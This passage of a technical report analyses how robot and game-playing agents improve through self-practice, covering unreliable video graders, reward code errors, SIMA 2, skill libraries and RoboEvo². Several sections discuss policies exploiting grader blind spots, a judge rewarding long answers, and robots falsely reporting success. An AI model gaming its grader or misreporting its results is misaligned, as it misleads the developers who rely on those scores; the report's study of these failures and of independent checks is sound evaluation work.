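The best model was wrong on about one in four attempts. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. Images of a fully inserted peg and a partly inserted one may differ by only a few dozen pixels. For example, a model could probably tell that a microwave door has swung shut, but not that the latch has caught.

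When the video was unclear, the models tended to judge the attempt successful. Navasardyan and colleagues studied this mainly in Gemma's written reasoning, so it may not hold for every model. Longer reasoning didn't help, and the models usually reasoned longer when they were wrong.

*FailBench* covers only table-top arms, and its 13 models don't include the strongest ones of September 2026, which may do better. Its finding that accuracy carries over poorly from one set of recordings to another is probably more durable. *Guardian* (2025) reports that its model recognises 91% of successes and 76% of failures on its makers' test sets, a balanced accuracy of about 0.84. In *FailBench*, Guardian scored 0.85 and 0.74 on the two sources its makers had built, but averaged only about 0.60 on the eleven other sources that contain both successes and failures.

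Lee and colleagues' model, RoboReward 8B, shows a similar drop. On their own benchmark of 2,831 human-checked episodes, it had the smallest error of 22 models, missing the correct score by 0.67 of a level on average. In *FailBench*, it ranked below nearly all the general-purpose models. The two benchmarks require different outputs, a score from 1 to 5 and a yes or no, but RoboReward 8B also had an advantage on the first because it had trained on other tasks from the same collections.

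*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that its grader reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new episodes from one model of robot. For recordings from unfamiliar labs and robots, the paper instead reports the chance that the grader ranks a random success above a random failure. This fell from 0.993 on the familiar robot to 0.890 on the unfamiliar recordings, slightly below the 0.900 the grader scored before it was trained on robot videos.

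### Why practice doesn't correct the grader

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* gives three conditions for a closed system to keep improving. The first is feedback that is informative and stays aligned with what an outside observer wants. (The section on ceilings discusses another condition, coverage.) Reinforcement learning is good at recovering from mistakes, but Schaul points out that "what can self-correct is behaviour given feedback, but not feedback itself".

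Suppose one developer wants the chair folded and another wants it unfolded, but both use the same reward code by accident. Their training runs will be identical, and will produce the same weights if they also use the same random numbers. Only one developer gets the right robot, but nothing computed during training can reveal who made the mistake, because that depends on what each developer wanted.

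A grader's errors do less harm if they occur at random. Take Guardian's figures from its own test sets, and let $p$ be the share of attempts that really succeed. The grader passes 91% of those and 24% of the rest, so its pass rate is

$$0.91\,p + 0.24\,(1-p) = 0.24 + 0.67\,p .$$

| Attempts that really succeed | Attempts the grader passes | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 70% |
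| 50% | 58% | 21% |
| 90% | 84% | 3% |

The pass rate still rises with $p$, so a policy that succeeds more often earns more reward, and training should improve the policy, though slowly. The problem is worst at the start, when only one attempt in ten succeeds and most of the attempts that pass are failures.

Grading errors tend to follow a pattern. If the camera can't distinguish a gripper on the handle from one just beside it, the grader will pass the same near-miss every time. A policy that learns this near-miss could pass every check without ever completing the task. Published error rates come from attempts that weren't optimised against the grader, so they probably understate the errors that appear during training.

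*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with text. One language model learned to set open-ended tasks and another learned to answer them, while a frozen copy of the original model judged the answers. The judge tended to favour long answers, so without a correction the answers kept getting longer. More practice would not have fixed this, and the researchers had to notice it and add a penalty for length.

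### From formal proofs to self-assessment

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks sources of feedback by reliability. The table's last column, which is not from the survey, applies this ranking to robots.

| Kind of feedback | Examples in the survey | Nearest equivalent for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers | None in the systems covered so far |
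| Execution feedback | Software tests, compilers | A programmed success test on simulator state |
| Learned judges | Reward models, language models as judges | A vision-language model that grades video |
| Intrinsic signals | A model's confidence, agreement among its own answers | A robot's own report of success |

A proof checker never accepts a false proof. Software tests are reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass them all and still be wrong. A learned judge is limited by its own competence, and a model's confidence is the easiest signal to game. The survey, a July 2026 preprint, reports that systems with more reliable feedback have shown stronger self-improvement, but it describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

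*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) suggests that the bottom row is worth including. The study examined simulated episodes in which the robot had reported success, 500 for each of two tasks. The report was false in 47.6% of the episodes for transferring an object and 31.8% of those for inserting one. Friction and starting positions varied between episodes, which may have made false reports more common than usual.

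RoboGen's reward code is hard to place in this ranking. It runs like a software test, but a language model wrote it and nothing checks it against the task. The chair's reward measured the joint angle perfectly but rewarded the wrong end of the range. The ranking covers how well a grader measures its target, so it doesn't account for a wrong target.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to train with one grader and test with another. Kwan and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-5.4-mini, to mark their final tests. One of their models raised its average score from 24.4 to 34.8. Its training judge didn't give those marks, so the gain can't come only from exploiting that judge. But both graders are language models and may share a bias toward long answers. For a robot, a person could write a success test without seeing the reward code. This takes work for each task, and it reveals problems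 without fixing them. The test also stops being independent once developers use it to choose between rewards, as Eureka does with $F$.

Combining video graders is easy but doesn't help much. Navasardyan and colleagues combined the three best models by vote, which raised balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.78 at about three times the cost. On contact-rich assembly, the vote reached only 0.55. Cropping the video to the part that shows the outcome gave a single model a similar gain of 2.3 points, correcting 223 errors but introducing 160 new ones.

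People are better graders, but they are slow. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, attempts lasted at most 70 steps, so 6,000 steps per task meant at least 86 attempts for a person to label. At that rate, the more than 400 tasks that AnyTask generated would need over 34,000 labels. Spot checks take far less work, but they miss rare faults. If 4% of reward functions are wrong, a random check of 20 tasks will find none of them about 44% of the time. Checking the highest-scoring attempts first would make sense, because a policy that exploits the grader should appear there.

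The grader can also learn, as World-VLA-Loop's does after each round. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward on about 45,000 examples. Most robot recordings show successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with a different instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, became a failed attempt to clean the pot. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 levels. But specialised training can make a grader worse elsewhere. In *FailBench*, all five specialised graders that allowed a direct comparison did worse than the general models they came from.

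An updated grader also needs labels from outside the loop, just as a learned simulator needs real recordings. Chen, Wang and Qu warn that if the grader learns from its own verdicts, the loop can reinforce the mistakes the model is most confident about. They consider it an open question whether improving graders this way stabilizes or makes their biases worse.

Updating the grader also makes progress harder to measure. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 70% after an update, the policy may have improved or the new grader may be more lenient. Developers can distinguish these explanations by scoring recordings from both rounds with the same version of the grader, preferably alongside some human labels.

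## The policy, and how its improvement is measured

Even when the grader is reliable, "the robot has improved" can mean different things. After a robot has practised a hundred generated tasks, its developers may have a hundred controllers, each of which does one task. They may have a large stock of recordings that could be used to train another robot. Or they may have a single policy that has improved at a wide range of tasks, including some it never practised.

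In an unfamiliar kitchen, only the single policy would be much use. To measure its progress, take a set $T$ of held-out tasks (tasks kept out of training) and average the policy's success rate $p_\theta(\tau)$ over them:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\lvert T\rvert}\sum_{\tau \in T} p_\theta(\tau).$$

The policy has improved across tasks if $J$ is higher after practice than before. This formula doesn't apply to a hundred separate controllers, because they don't share one $\theta$. Recordings have no $\theta$ until someone trains a policy on them, and $J$ then depends on the training method as well as the recordings.

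### What RoboGen learns

RoboGen produces controllers and recordings. Wang and colleagues describe its output as an endless stream of skill demonstrations and hope such recordings will eventually help build general-purpose robots.

A person judged videos of policies trained on 69 generated tasks, with several training runs per task. The average success rate across runs was 0.774.

This number measures how reliable the training is. It doesn't compare the robot before and after, so a system that learned every task from scratch could keep scoring 0.774 indefinitely. Success also varied widely by task. Of the 50 tasks that involve rigid objects, mostly with moving parts, 19 worked in every run, opening a microwave door worked in a quarter of runs, and opening a dispenser lid never worked.

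The test included only tasks with correct rewards, but 19 of the 155 generated tasks had a faulty scene or reward. The 50 tested tasks averaged 0.745, so if they are typical and the faulty ones always fail, a newly proposed task would lead to a learned skill in about $0.745 \times 136/155 \approx 65\%$ of runs.

The policy's weights account for only part of the 0.774, because some of the success also comes from code that doesn't learn. On 12 tasks with moving parts, Wang and colleagues removed the ready-made routines for grasping and approaching objects, so that reinforcement learning had to do everything. Most of the tasks then failed completely. Normally, these routines bring the gripper to the door and attach it, so the policy has to learn only the pull.

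The RoboGen paper, including its appendix, describes no transfer of weights between tasks. Each sub-task gets its own million steps of practice, and RoboGen apparently starts with a new network each time, even if it has already learned to open many other doors.

For legged robots and soft materials, RoboGen produces no policy network that could be transferred. To make a legged robot jump, it uses the cross-entropy method, which tries many random sequences of joint angles in the simulator, keeps the best and searches near them. For dough, it adjusts one sequence of movements in 300 small steps. Both methods produce a plan for one situation.

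RoboGen's success rate averaged 0.83 across its 12 tasks for legged robots. Chen and colleagues later ran several of these systems themselves, but left out RoboGen's legged tasks because the learning performance was very poor. Neither team explains the difference, which may come from the released code or from different standards for success.

### Training one policy on many generated tasks

The next step is distillation, which here means training one policy on the recordings from many tasks. Chen and colleagues tried this with GenSim, RoboGen and BBSEA. They sorted each system's tasks into groups and trained one policy per group to imitate the recordings. They used Diffusion Policy, in which a network refines random numbers into a short series of movements.

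The study tested each policy on the same group of tasks it had trained on, with the changes of scene, colour and starting position mentioned earlier. This is easier than the test on "unseen tasks" that the abstract describes.

| System | Group | Tasks in the group | Score after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim | Placement | 19 | 0.32 |
| GenSim | Piles | 11 | 0.20 |
| GenSim | Stacking | 30 | 0.15 |
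| GenSim | Assembling | 14 | 0.08 |
| RoboGen | Table-top | 17 | 0 |
| RoboGen | Ground | 15 | 0 |
| BBSEA | Table-top | 49 | 0 |
| BBSEA | Drawer | 26 | 0 |

(GenSim's scores are rewards on a scale where 1 means success, so 0.32 doesn't necessarily mean that 32% of attempts succeeded.)

Chen and colleagues blame the recordings for much of the failure. The identical starting states are one problem, and another is that RoboGen's reinforcement learning doesn't produce very good demonstrations. BBSEA's tasks are repetitive. Its pipeline usually discards failed attempts, but the study seems to have kept them. If so, the BBSEA policies learned to imitate failures too. GenSim's demonstrations were easier to imitate because each consists of only a few high-level movements, such as moving the gripper to a given point.

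RoboGen's tasks may still be useful for training a general policy, despite the zeros. For GenSim and RoboGen, the policies received camera images and the robot's joint positions, but apparently no written instruction. A policy trained on 17 table-top tasks would have had to guess from the images which one to do. Chen and colleagues also didn't tune the method for each system. They give no scores for unchanged scenes, so it is hard to tell whether the policies failed to generalize or never learned the recorded tasks at all.

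Other teams have had more success. Yu and Liu's combined policies, which do follow written instructions, earned a mean reward of 0.83 on held-out tasks, and GenSim's own policy did well on a physical arm after some extra training on real recordings. AnyTask's 44% on a physical arm is a different kind of result because it used a separate policy for each task.

### SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games

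None of these experiments follows one policy through repeated rounds of practice with the task proposer removed. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) does, but with an agent that plays 3D video games, not a robot. The agent receives the screen image and a written instruction, and responds with key presses and mouse movements. It never has to deal with a slipping gripper or a sticking hinge, so its results provide little evidence about the physical side of a robot's skill. But its loop has the same parts as generative simulation, so it is useful for working out where a gain comes from.

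The policy is a language model that the SIMA Team built from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The team trained it on a mixture of ordinary Gemini data and recorded gameplay, most of it from people. In some recording sessions, one person gave live instructions while another played. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks with programmed success checks. Most of those tasks also came from people.

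This training accounts for most of what SIMA 2 can do before it practises by itself. The team tested Gemini models without it on the ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of attempts and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. The trained agent came close to human players on many of the same kinds of tasks. (These are 2025 models. GPT-6 Astra's results with simulated robot arms suggest that models without such training have become less helpless, although the two tests aren't comparable.)

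The low baselines also show that a model can be poor at playing a game and still be useful for setting tasks and judging videos. Both of those jobs go to Gemini in the self-improvement loop:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current state of the game and gives the agent an instruction that it will probably be able to carry out. It can change the instruction as the agent plays.
2. The agent attempts the task.
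3. Another Gemini model, the grader, watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100. The rubric covers whether the agent finished the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The system adds the scored attempt to a bank of experience, and the agent trains on it.

Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (2025) describes this as a cycle in which each generation's experience helps train the next. Neither account gives a formula for the training step, so it isn't clear exactly how the scores affect the weights. Neither describes training the task setter or the grader during the loop. In the notation of the microwave example, only $\theta$ and the text in the task setter's prompt change.

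Google DeepMind also emphasises that the agent can learn a new game without further human-generated data. That fairly describes the practice data, but people still wrote the prompts and adjusted the rubric until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

### Practice on a fixed list of tasks

The SIMA Team ran the main experiments in ASKA, a Viking survival game that they had kept out of all earlier training. ASKA is hard for newcomers. On their first attempts, people who had played other video games but not ASKA succeeded at about 32% of 25 sampled tasks.

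For the first experiment, the team removed the task setter and used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter, walking to the rain collector and opening the menu of a workshop. The agent attempted the tasks, Gemini scored the videos, and the agent trained on the scored attempts over several rounds. The share of tasks on which it scored above 50 rose from less than a quarter to all of them, and its final average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

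Since the list of tasks and the game stayed the same, and the grader apparently did too, the rise in scores must come from the policy's weights. Self-generated tasks therefore aren't necessary for this kind of improvement. An agent can improve a lot by practising tasks that people chose, provided something scores its attempts.

The experiment provides less evidence about how general the new skill is. ASKA was a held-out game, but the agent was tested on the tasks it had practised, so the result doesn't measure $J$. An agent can also pass the threshold without succeeding every time. If a task's score is an average over attempts, as seems likely, an agent whose scores alternate between 30 and 80 would average 55 and count as successful. The comparison with people also needs care, because the rubric penalizes unnecessary actions. Someone who gathered the berries but looked around on the way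 might lose points.

### Adding the task setter back

In the full loop, the task setter chose what to practise. The team told it to concentrate on skills that help a player advance, such as crafting and building, and it received the agent's evaluation results so that it could target weaknesses. One weakness was ASKA's crafting menu, which looks quite different from the menus in the training games. The agent handled it badly at first but learned to use it after focused practice.

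To test the effect of practice, a person gave the agent instructions for working through the game's technology tree, the sequence in which a player gathers materials and unlocks tools and buildings. The agent that had practised got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

This suggests that self-generated tasks are useful for widening the range of things the agent learns. Training on a fixed list can make the agent better at the listed tasks, but someone has to think of adding the crafting menu. The task setter can detect that the agent is weak there and give it practice. *SIMA 2* makes the same distinction between improving existing skills and adding new ones.

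Still, the experiment doesn't measure how much the task setter contributed. Measuring that would require a second agent that practiced the same amount on a fixed list of tasks and then attempted the same technology tree. That agent might also have built a shelter. The person giving the instructions could have influenced the result too, since a better sequence of instructions makes the game easier.

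### Held-out scenes in Genie 3

The SIMA Team also tested whether practice carries over to new places. Genie 3, the learned simulator, generated photorealistic scenes. The agent practised in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. The team then tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom.

Scores rose on nearly all the practised tasks, often by 25 points or more. In the natural scenes, the agent that had practised beat the original on most tasks. Because both the tasks and the scenes were new, this comes closer to measuring $J$ than the ASKA experiment with its fixed task list. But the tasks mainly involved finding the way to something, so the result doesn't show that a policy can transfer a skill such as crafting or opening a door.

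The agent seems to have practised on a fixed set of tasks here as well. The paper describes collecting attempts, scoring them and training on them, but doesn't mention a task setter choosing the urban tasks. If the set was fixed, the policy improved on held-out tasks without training on self-generated ones, which strengthens the conclusion from ASKA.

### Scores from the training grader

The same kind of Gemini grader that supplied the training scores also graded the fixed list in ASKA and the Genie 3 results. The agent may therefore have learned to play better, to produce videos that Gemini rates highly, or both. Either would change the policy's weights and raise the score. The rubric had earlier agreed with human preferences, which gives the scores some support, but the team checked this on a small set of recordings that the agent hadn't optimised for the grader.

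As some direct evidence of better play, the team shows the agent finding the rain collector and putting out a campfire after practice, which it couldn't do before. Progress through the technology tree is stronger evidence because the game's rules determine whether a shelter exists, however good a video of the agent looks.

The team also had an independent test for the fixed list, or at least for similar tasks. To compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor in ASKA, they had written programs that detect particular on-screen text, such as the message shown when the player picks something up. For other games, they showed each video to five human raters. Running the improved agent through the ASKA programs would have shown how much of the gain remained under a different grader, but *SIMA 2* doesn't report this.

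Nor does it report whether practice in ASKA made the agent worse at other games, which is a real possibility. The initial training on gameplay and the reinforcement learning that followed had already reduced Flash-Lite's scores on tests unrelated to games:

| Test | Change after training on gameplay | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
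| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

(Both columns compare the agent with the original Gemini model, as a percentage of that model's score.)

The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, and for a game-playing agent they probably are. But they show why a test of improvement should include tasks the policy could already do.

### Tracing a gain to one part

The fixed list in ASKA is a good example of a more general procedure, in which developers remove or freeze one part of the loop, repeat the training, and compare the results. Several experiments described earlier did this with other parts.

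| Part | Comparison | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Task proposer | Use a fixed list, or keep the proposer's weights frozen | SIMA 2 in ASKA; Tool-R0's frozen generator |
| Simulator | Freeze it, or update it with the same amount of old data | Rollback; WoVR |
| Grader | Train with different graders, then test with another one | RoboReward's comparison of people and models |
| Stored notes and code | Delete them, or stop adding to them | AURA without its database |
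| Policy | Freeze its weights while everything else changes | SimWorld Studio's navigation agent |

A full protocol for a robot could go as follows:

1. Before training, choose a set of held-out tasks and an independent grader, such as a programmed check or a person. Don't use either for training or for choosing between versions, and don't change them later. When the SIMA Team made their own tests stricter, the old SIMA 1 agent's success rates fell even though the agent was the same.
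2. Test the old and new policies under identical conditions, with the same simulator or robot, the same stored notes and the same helper models. Include some older tasks, to check for lost skills.
3. Repeat the training from the old weights with one part frozen or replaced. Keep the amount of practice the same, since otherwise the extra practice could explain the difference.
4. Repeat the comparison with several training runs, because two runs of the same system can give quite different policies.

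Suppose the robot that couldn't heat soup in March but could in June also raised its success rate in ordinary use from 30% to 70%. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Policy | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| March | March's simulator, grader and notes | 30% |
| March | June's simulator, grader and notes | 45% |
| June | June's simulator, grader and notes | 70% |
| March | Held-out tasks, independent grader | 20% |
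| June | Held-out tasks, independent grader | 35% |
| Retrained from March with March's task proposer | Held-out tasks, independent grader | 31% |

The old policy scores 15 points higher when moved to June's set-up, so at least 15 points of the 40-point rise do not come from better weights. On the independent test, the new policy scores 15 points higher than the old one. Retraining with March's task proposer recovers 11 of those points, so the updated proposer accounts for the other 4.

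Small differences like this are expensive to confirm. If each policy gets $n$ independent trials and the success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much it varies by chance) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Each policy needs about 70 trials for the 15-point difference to be twice its standard error. The 4-point difference needs about 1,100, far more than the 150 trials in Rollback's comparison on block removal. These counts don't account for variation between training runs, which in ALMA was larger than the effect of the language model's proposals. A simulator can easily run thousands of trials, but its errors affect the test.

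The separate contributions also may not add up to the total improvement. A better task proposer may help only if the simulator can represent the harder tasks it suggests. Updating either part alone would then achieve little. To detect this, the developers have to test the two changes together as well as separately.

Step 2 gives both policies the same stored notes and code, so measuring the effect of these requires an extra run without them. If the new policy outperforms the old one with the notes and code but not without them, its advantage depends on having both the new policy and the stored material. If the old policy does just as well as the new one once it has the new notes and code, the gain comes from the stored material.

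## Stored skills, code and notes around a frozen model

If the stored material accounts for all of a gain, the system has improved without any neural network changing. Engineers call this material a harness, and it can include programs, notes on past failures, and rules for choosing which program or policy handles each part of a task.

Suppose a frozen language model controls a robot by writing short programs. After several failures, it writes one that opens the microwave, and a check confirms that the door is open. The system saves the program, a note to approach the handle from the side, and a rule that sends door tasks to this program. The next day, the same model opens the door on the first attempt. Deleting the program, note and rule would undo the improvement, and copying them to another robot might transfer it.

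This design follows Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *ENPIRE* that Voyager built a library of reusable skills by setting its own curriculum and checking its own work, which was practical because attempts in Minecraft required almost no resources. Voyager's library stored ways of doing tasks, unlike GenSim's, which stored the tasks themselves.

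### A skill library built through play

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, brought the idea to robot arms. Their system, RATs, practises in simulation before anyone gives it a task. A language model reads the scene, the skill library and the notes on past failures, and suggests several tasks. An ordinary formula then picks the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{novelty} \times 4\,\bar r\,(1-\bar r).$$

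Novelty is high for combinations of object and skill that the robot has rarely tried, and $\bar r$ is the average past success rate of the skills the task needs. The second factor peaks at $\bar r = 0.5$, so tasks of intermediate difficulty score highest on it, as they do under R-Zero's reward. But RATs calculates this factor from stored counts, so the proposer can stay frozen.

Other agents plan the task, write the robot's program, check each step and diagnose failures. After a success, the system extracts useful functions from the program and adds them to the library as "experimental". Functions that keep working become "verified" and get priority. If a function keeps failing, the system hides it from the planner.

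On LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO that changes the positions of objects or the task itself, RATs succeeded in 43.8% of attempts and CaP-Agent0, a coding agent that hadn't practised, in 23.2%. But RATs also uses more planners and checkers, so the 20.6-point difference doesn't measure the library alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the finished library to CaP-Agent0. Its success rate rose by 8.9 points in RoboSuite, a simulator that RATs hadn't practised in, and by 8.8 points in a preliminary test on real robots. The agent was otherwise the same, so those gains came from the stored code.

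### Repairs that also train the policy

RATs saves what it learns as code and has no policy network to train. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboEvo²*, a November paper, train a policy as well. (This is the third team led by a Liu in this report.) On LIBERO-PRO, the policy is $\pi_{0.5}$, which has already learned from human demonstrations. The harness starts with programs from RATs and a related toolkit, and a frozen GPT-6 Astra acts as the coding agent. Each round works as follows:

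1. The policy attempts a batch of tasks by itself, and a success check separates the successes from the failures.
2. For each failure, the coding agent studies the recorded images, looks up similar cases in its notes, and tries three kinds of repair in parallel. It can write a program, write one with a human demonstration of a similar task as a guide, or write one that calls the policy for part of the movement.
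3. The system runs the repairs and revises them until one succeeds or the budget runs out. If several succeed, it keeps the one with the smoothest motion.
4. A verified repair enters the harness as a new or revised program, a note or a routing rule. To stay there, it must not break earlier successes that use the same program.
5. The policy trains on its own successful attempts and on the successful repairs.
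6. The system tests the new policy and the new harness on development tasks, and keeps each update only if it raises the success rate.

In one case, the robot pulled at a drawer with its fingers pointing down, and the drawer stayed closed. With the repaired program, the robot put its fingers horizontally behind the handle and opened the drawer. The change went into the general program for pulling drawers, so later tasks could use it.

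Some repairs start from exactly the state where the policy went wrong. This gives the policy a pair of examples to compare, the failed movement and the corrected one. Let $\delta^+$ be the change in the policy's loss on the correction since the start of the round, and $\delta^-$ the change in its loss on the failed movement. Training adds the penalty

$$\big(\max(\delta^+ - \delta^-,\, -m) + m\big)^2,$$

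which reaches zero once the loss on the correction has fallen by a margin $m$ relative to the loss on the failure. The policy therefore learns which movement to avoid as well as which to copy. After one round, the policy succeeded in 20.1% of attempts with imitation alone and 29.9% with this penalty. A further term, which discourages any rise in the loss on the correction and too large a rise in the loss on the failed movement, raised the rate to 32.1%.

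Another penalty discourages changes to weights that matter for older tasks. Without it, the final policy did just as well on LIBERO-PRO (84.3% against 84.1%), but its success rate on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 92.5% to 72.0%.

### Where the improvement is stored

After every round, Liu and colleagues report one score for the policy running alone, without stored programs or a language model, and another with GPT-6 Astra directing the policy and the stored programs step by step.

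| Round on LIBERO-PRO | Policy alone | Policy with harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11.0% | 30.4% | 19.4 |
| 1 | 32.1% | 46.1% | 14.0 |
| 3 | 52.3% | 68.3% | 16.0 |
| 5 | 76.4% | 86.0% | 9.6 |
| 8 | 84.1% | 90.5% | 6.4 |

The policy is tested without the harness, so the rise in its score from 11.0% to 84.1% must come from the weights. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since three complete runs ended between 82.1% and 84.9%. The combined score could rise because of the policy, the harness or both. The gap between the two scores measures how much the robot still depends on the harness and on GPT-6 Astra while working. It fell from 19.4 points to 6.4 as the policy learned many of the repairs.

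The harness's contribution can also grow as the policy improves. On RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, it grew from 2.8 points to 9.9 over five rounds, as the policy alone improved from 46.0% to 77.5% and the policy with the harness improved from 48.8% to 87.4%.

A score for the policy alone shows where a skill is stored but not where it came from. To find the source, Liu and colleagues froze one side of the loop at a time and ran three rounds on LIBERO-PRO.

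| What could change | Policy alone | Policy with harness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 11.0% | 30.4% |
| The harness | 11.0% | 46.1% |
| The policy | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Both | 52.3% | 68.3% |

With every network frozen, changes to the harness alone added 15.7 points. Improving the harness during training also helped the policy indirectly. Tested without the harness, the policy reached 52.3% when the harness had kept changing and 33.6% when it hadn't. A better harness produces more repairs, which become better training data.

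The comparison of repair methods also supports this. After one round, the policy reached 21.0% if the agent could only write programs, 28.6% with demonstrations as a guide, 29.0% with calls to the policy, and 32.1% with all three. Letting the program call the policy therefore helped the agent produce better training data for that policy.

These tests used new starting positions for tasks that the system had practised, so they don't measure performance on held-out tasks. They also don't show what happens when the system chooses its own tasks, because people chose the tasks in both LIBERO-PRO and RoboTwin.

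### Self-proposed tasks in MolmoSpaces

The experiment in MolmoSpaces, a collection of simulated scenes for robots, is closer to generative simulation. Liu and colleagues extended the exploration process from RATs, in which a frozen language model looks at a scene and proposes goals. The coding agent searches for programs that achieve those goals, and the policy trains on the verified results.

It is less clear who verifies the attempts. In RATs, another agent judges whether the robot achieved the proposed goal. Liu and colleagues say only that they used verified attempts, and don't describe a separate check for self-proposed tasks. Elsewhere, they use a success check for each task and suggest that a vision-language model could replace it. How attempts are verified matters because a newly invented task has no hand-written check, and video graders make the mistakes described earlier.

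The final test covered 40 tasks of four kinds, with ten trials each.

| System | Open | Close | Pick up | Pick and place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | 14% | 36% | 23% | 11% | 21.0% |
| RATs | 20% | 73% | 37% | 22% | 38.0% |
| RoboEvo², policy alone | 9% | 99% | 70% | 50% | 57.0% |
| RoboEvo², policy with harness | 32% | 100% | 73% | 58% | 65.8% |

Liu and colleagues give no score for the policy before it practised, so its 57.0% doesn't show how much it gained from self-proposed practice. The comparison with RATs doesn't show this either, because RoboEvo² adds a pretrained policy and uses a newer coding model. The policy may have had some of its skill at closing things before it practised. At opening things, the trained policy did worse than the programs RATs wrote.

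The experiment also didn't include a version that practised on a fixed list of tasks, so it can't show what the self-proposed tasks contributed. It does show that the loop can run on self-proposed tasks and produce a policy that works alone.

### What feedback adds to a saved program

RoboEvo²'s combined score requires GPT-6 Astra in every episode. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a saved skill could work without the model that wrote it, and tried to measure what repeated self-improvement adds.

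The coding agent, Claude Code, writes two drafts of a program for one RoboTwin task. The system keeps the better draft, and the agent can repair it for up to ten rounds, using results from a fixed set of object layouts. The system then freezes the program and tests it on 100 layouts drawn only after the freeze. To pass, the program must succeed at least 95 times with no safety aborts, such as one triggered by knocking a bowl out of the work area.

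Bai and colleagues' coding agent made 20 attempts to produce skills for seven tasks. Seven programs passed, covering four of the tasks, and five of those programs were first drafts that needed no repair. The researchers ran three of the passing programs on new layouts without a language model, and the programs succeeded 148 times out of 150. DeepSeek-flash, which read only a description of each skill and called its functions, succeeded 147 times and cost less than a tenth of a cent per episode. Each passing program cost $4.29 to $8.22 in coding-agent fees, or $55 if the failed attempts are included.

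Bai and colleagues ran three more campaigns on a hard task, stacking three bowls, to find out what repair contributes. In each round, one agent wrote a program from scratch, another revised the previous version without seeing its results on the fixed layouts, and a third revised it with those results. All three could test their code in practice runs. The scores below come from 45 hidden layouts.

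| Comparison | Average difference per round |
|---|---|
| Revision without the results, against a new program | +8.7 layouts |
| Revision with the results, against revision without them | +1.5 layouts |
| Revision with the results, against a new program | +10.2 layouts |

About 85% of the advantage came from keeping the previous version and working on it. The results on the fixed layouts added little to the advantage, although the agents still learned from their practice runs. The effect was in the same direction in all three campaigns, but three are too few to rule out chance, and they covered only one task.

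Earlier campaigns suggest that the main benefit of repair is reliability. Repair beat rewriting on average in all eight campaigns that compared them. When Bai and colleagues compared only the best version from each method, repair won five times and rewriting won three. A lucky rewrite can be as good as a repaired program, but others are very poor. In one campaign, rewrites succeeded on between 4 and 44 of the 45 layouts.

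In nine campaigns with Claude Code, no program for the three-bowl task passed the exam. The programs often stacked the bowls but sometimes knocked something out of the work area. In the last three campaigns, the agent could see these accidents in its results, and it reduced but did not eliminate them. Bai and colleagues suspect the accidents were caused by the motion planner, which ignores the objects on the table and which the agent couldn't change.

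### Agents that edit the training code

In RoboGen, only the developers could change the training algorithm. Xiao and colleagues had coding agents change it in ENPIRE, and ran the experiments on up to eight physical two-armed robots.

People first help the agents set up each task. Using human feedback and a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, the agents write a routine that resets the scene and a program that detects success. The routine and the program then stay fixed while the agents read research papers, edit the training code, train policies, run them on the robots and study the logs. The agents share their code and copy changes that worked for other agents. The language models are frozen, but the training code, the notes and the policy's weights all change.

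One task was to insert pins into 4-millimetre holes, with a target of 50 successes in a row. The most useful single idea was to add a term that keeps the policy close to demonstrated movements during reinforcement learning, which raised the agents' average best success rate by 10.8 points. Later changes added about a point each. One agent with one robot took more than 90 minutes to reach near-perfect success, while eight agent-robot pairs took about 40 minutes.

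ENPIRE's headline success rate of 99% allows up to eight retries, so it isn't the chance of succeeding at the first attempt. A robot making eight independent attempts would need only a 44% chance of success on each to reach 99% overall. Xiao and colleagues stress that the retries aren't independent, because the robot responds to what went wrong, and that recovery is a useful skill in itself.

The agents had more trouble using controllers written as code to push a T-shaped block into place. All three types of agent succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the physical robot, where friction and the block's movements varied.

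### A coach that the policy no longer needs

RoboEvo² and ENPIRE use coding agents to improve training. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in a simpler role. Its policies could usually do short tasks such as opening a cabinet, but often stalled partway through longer ones. Once stalled, they made no further progress in 97% of continuations.

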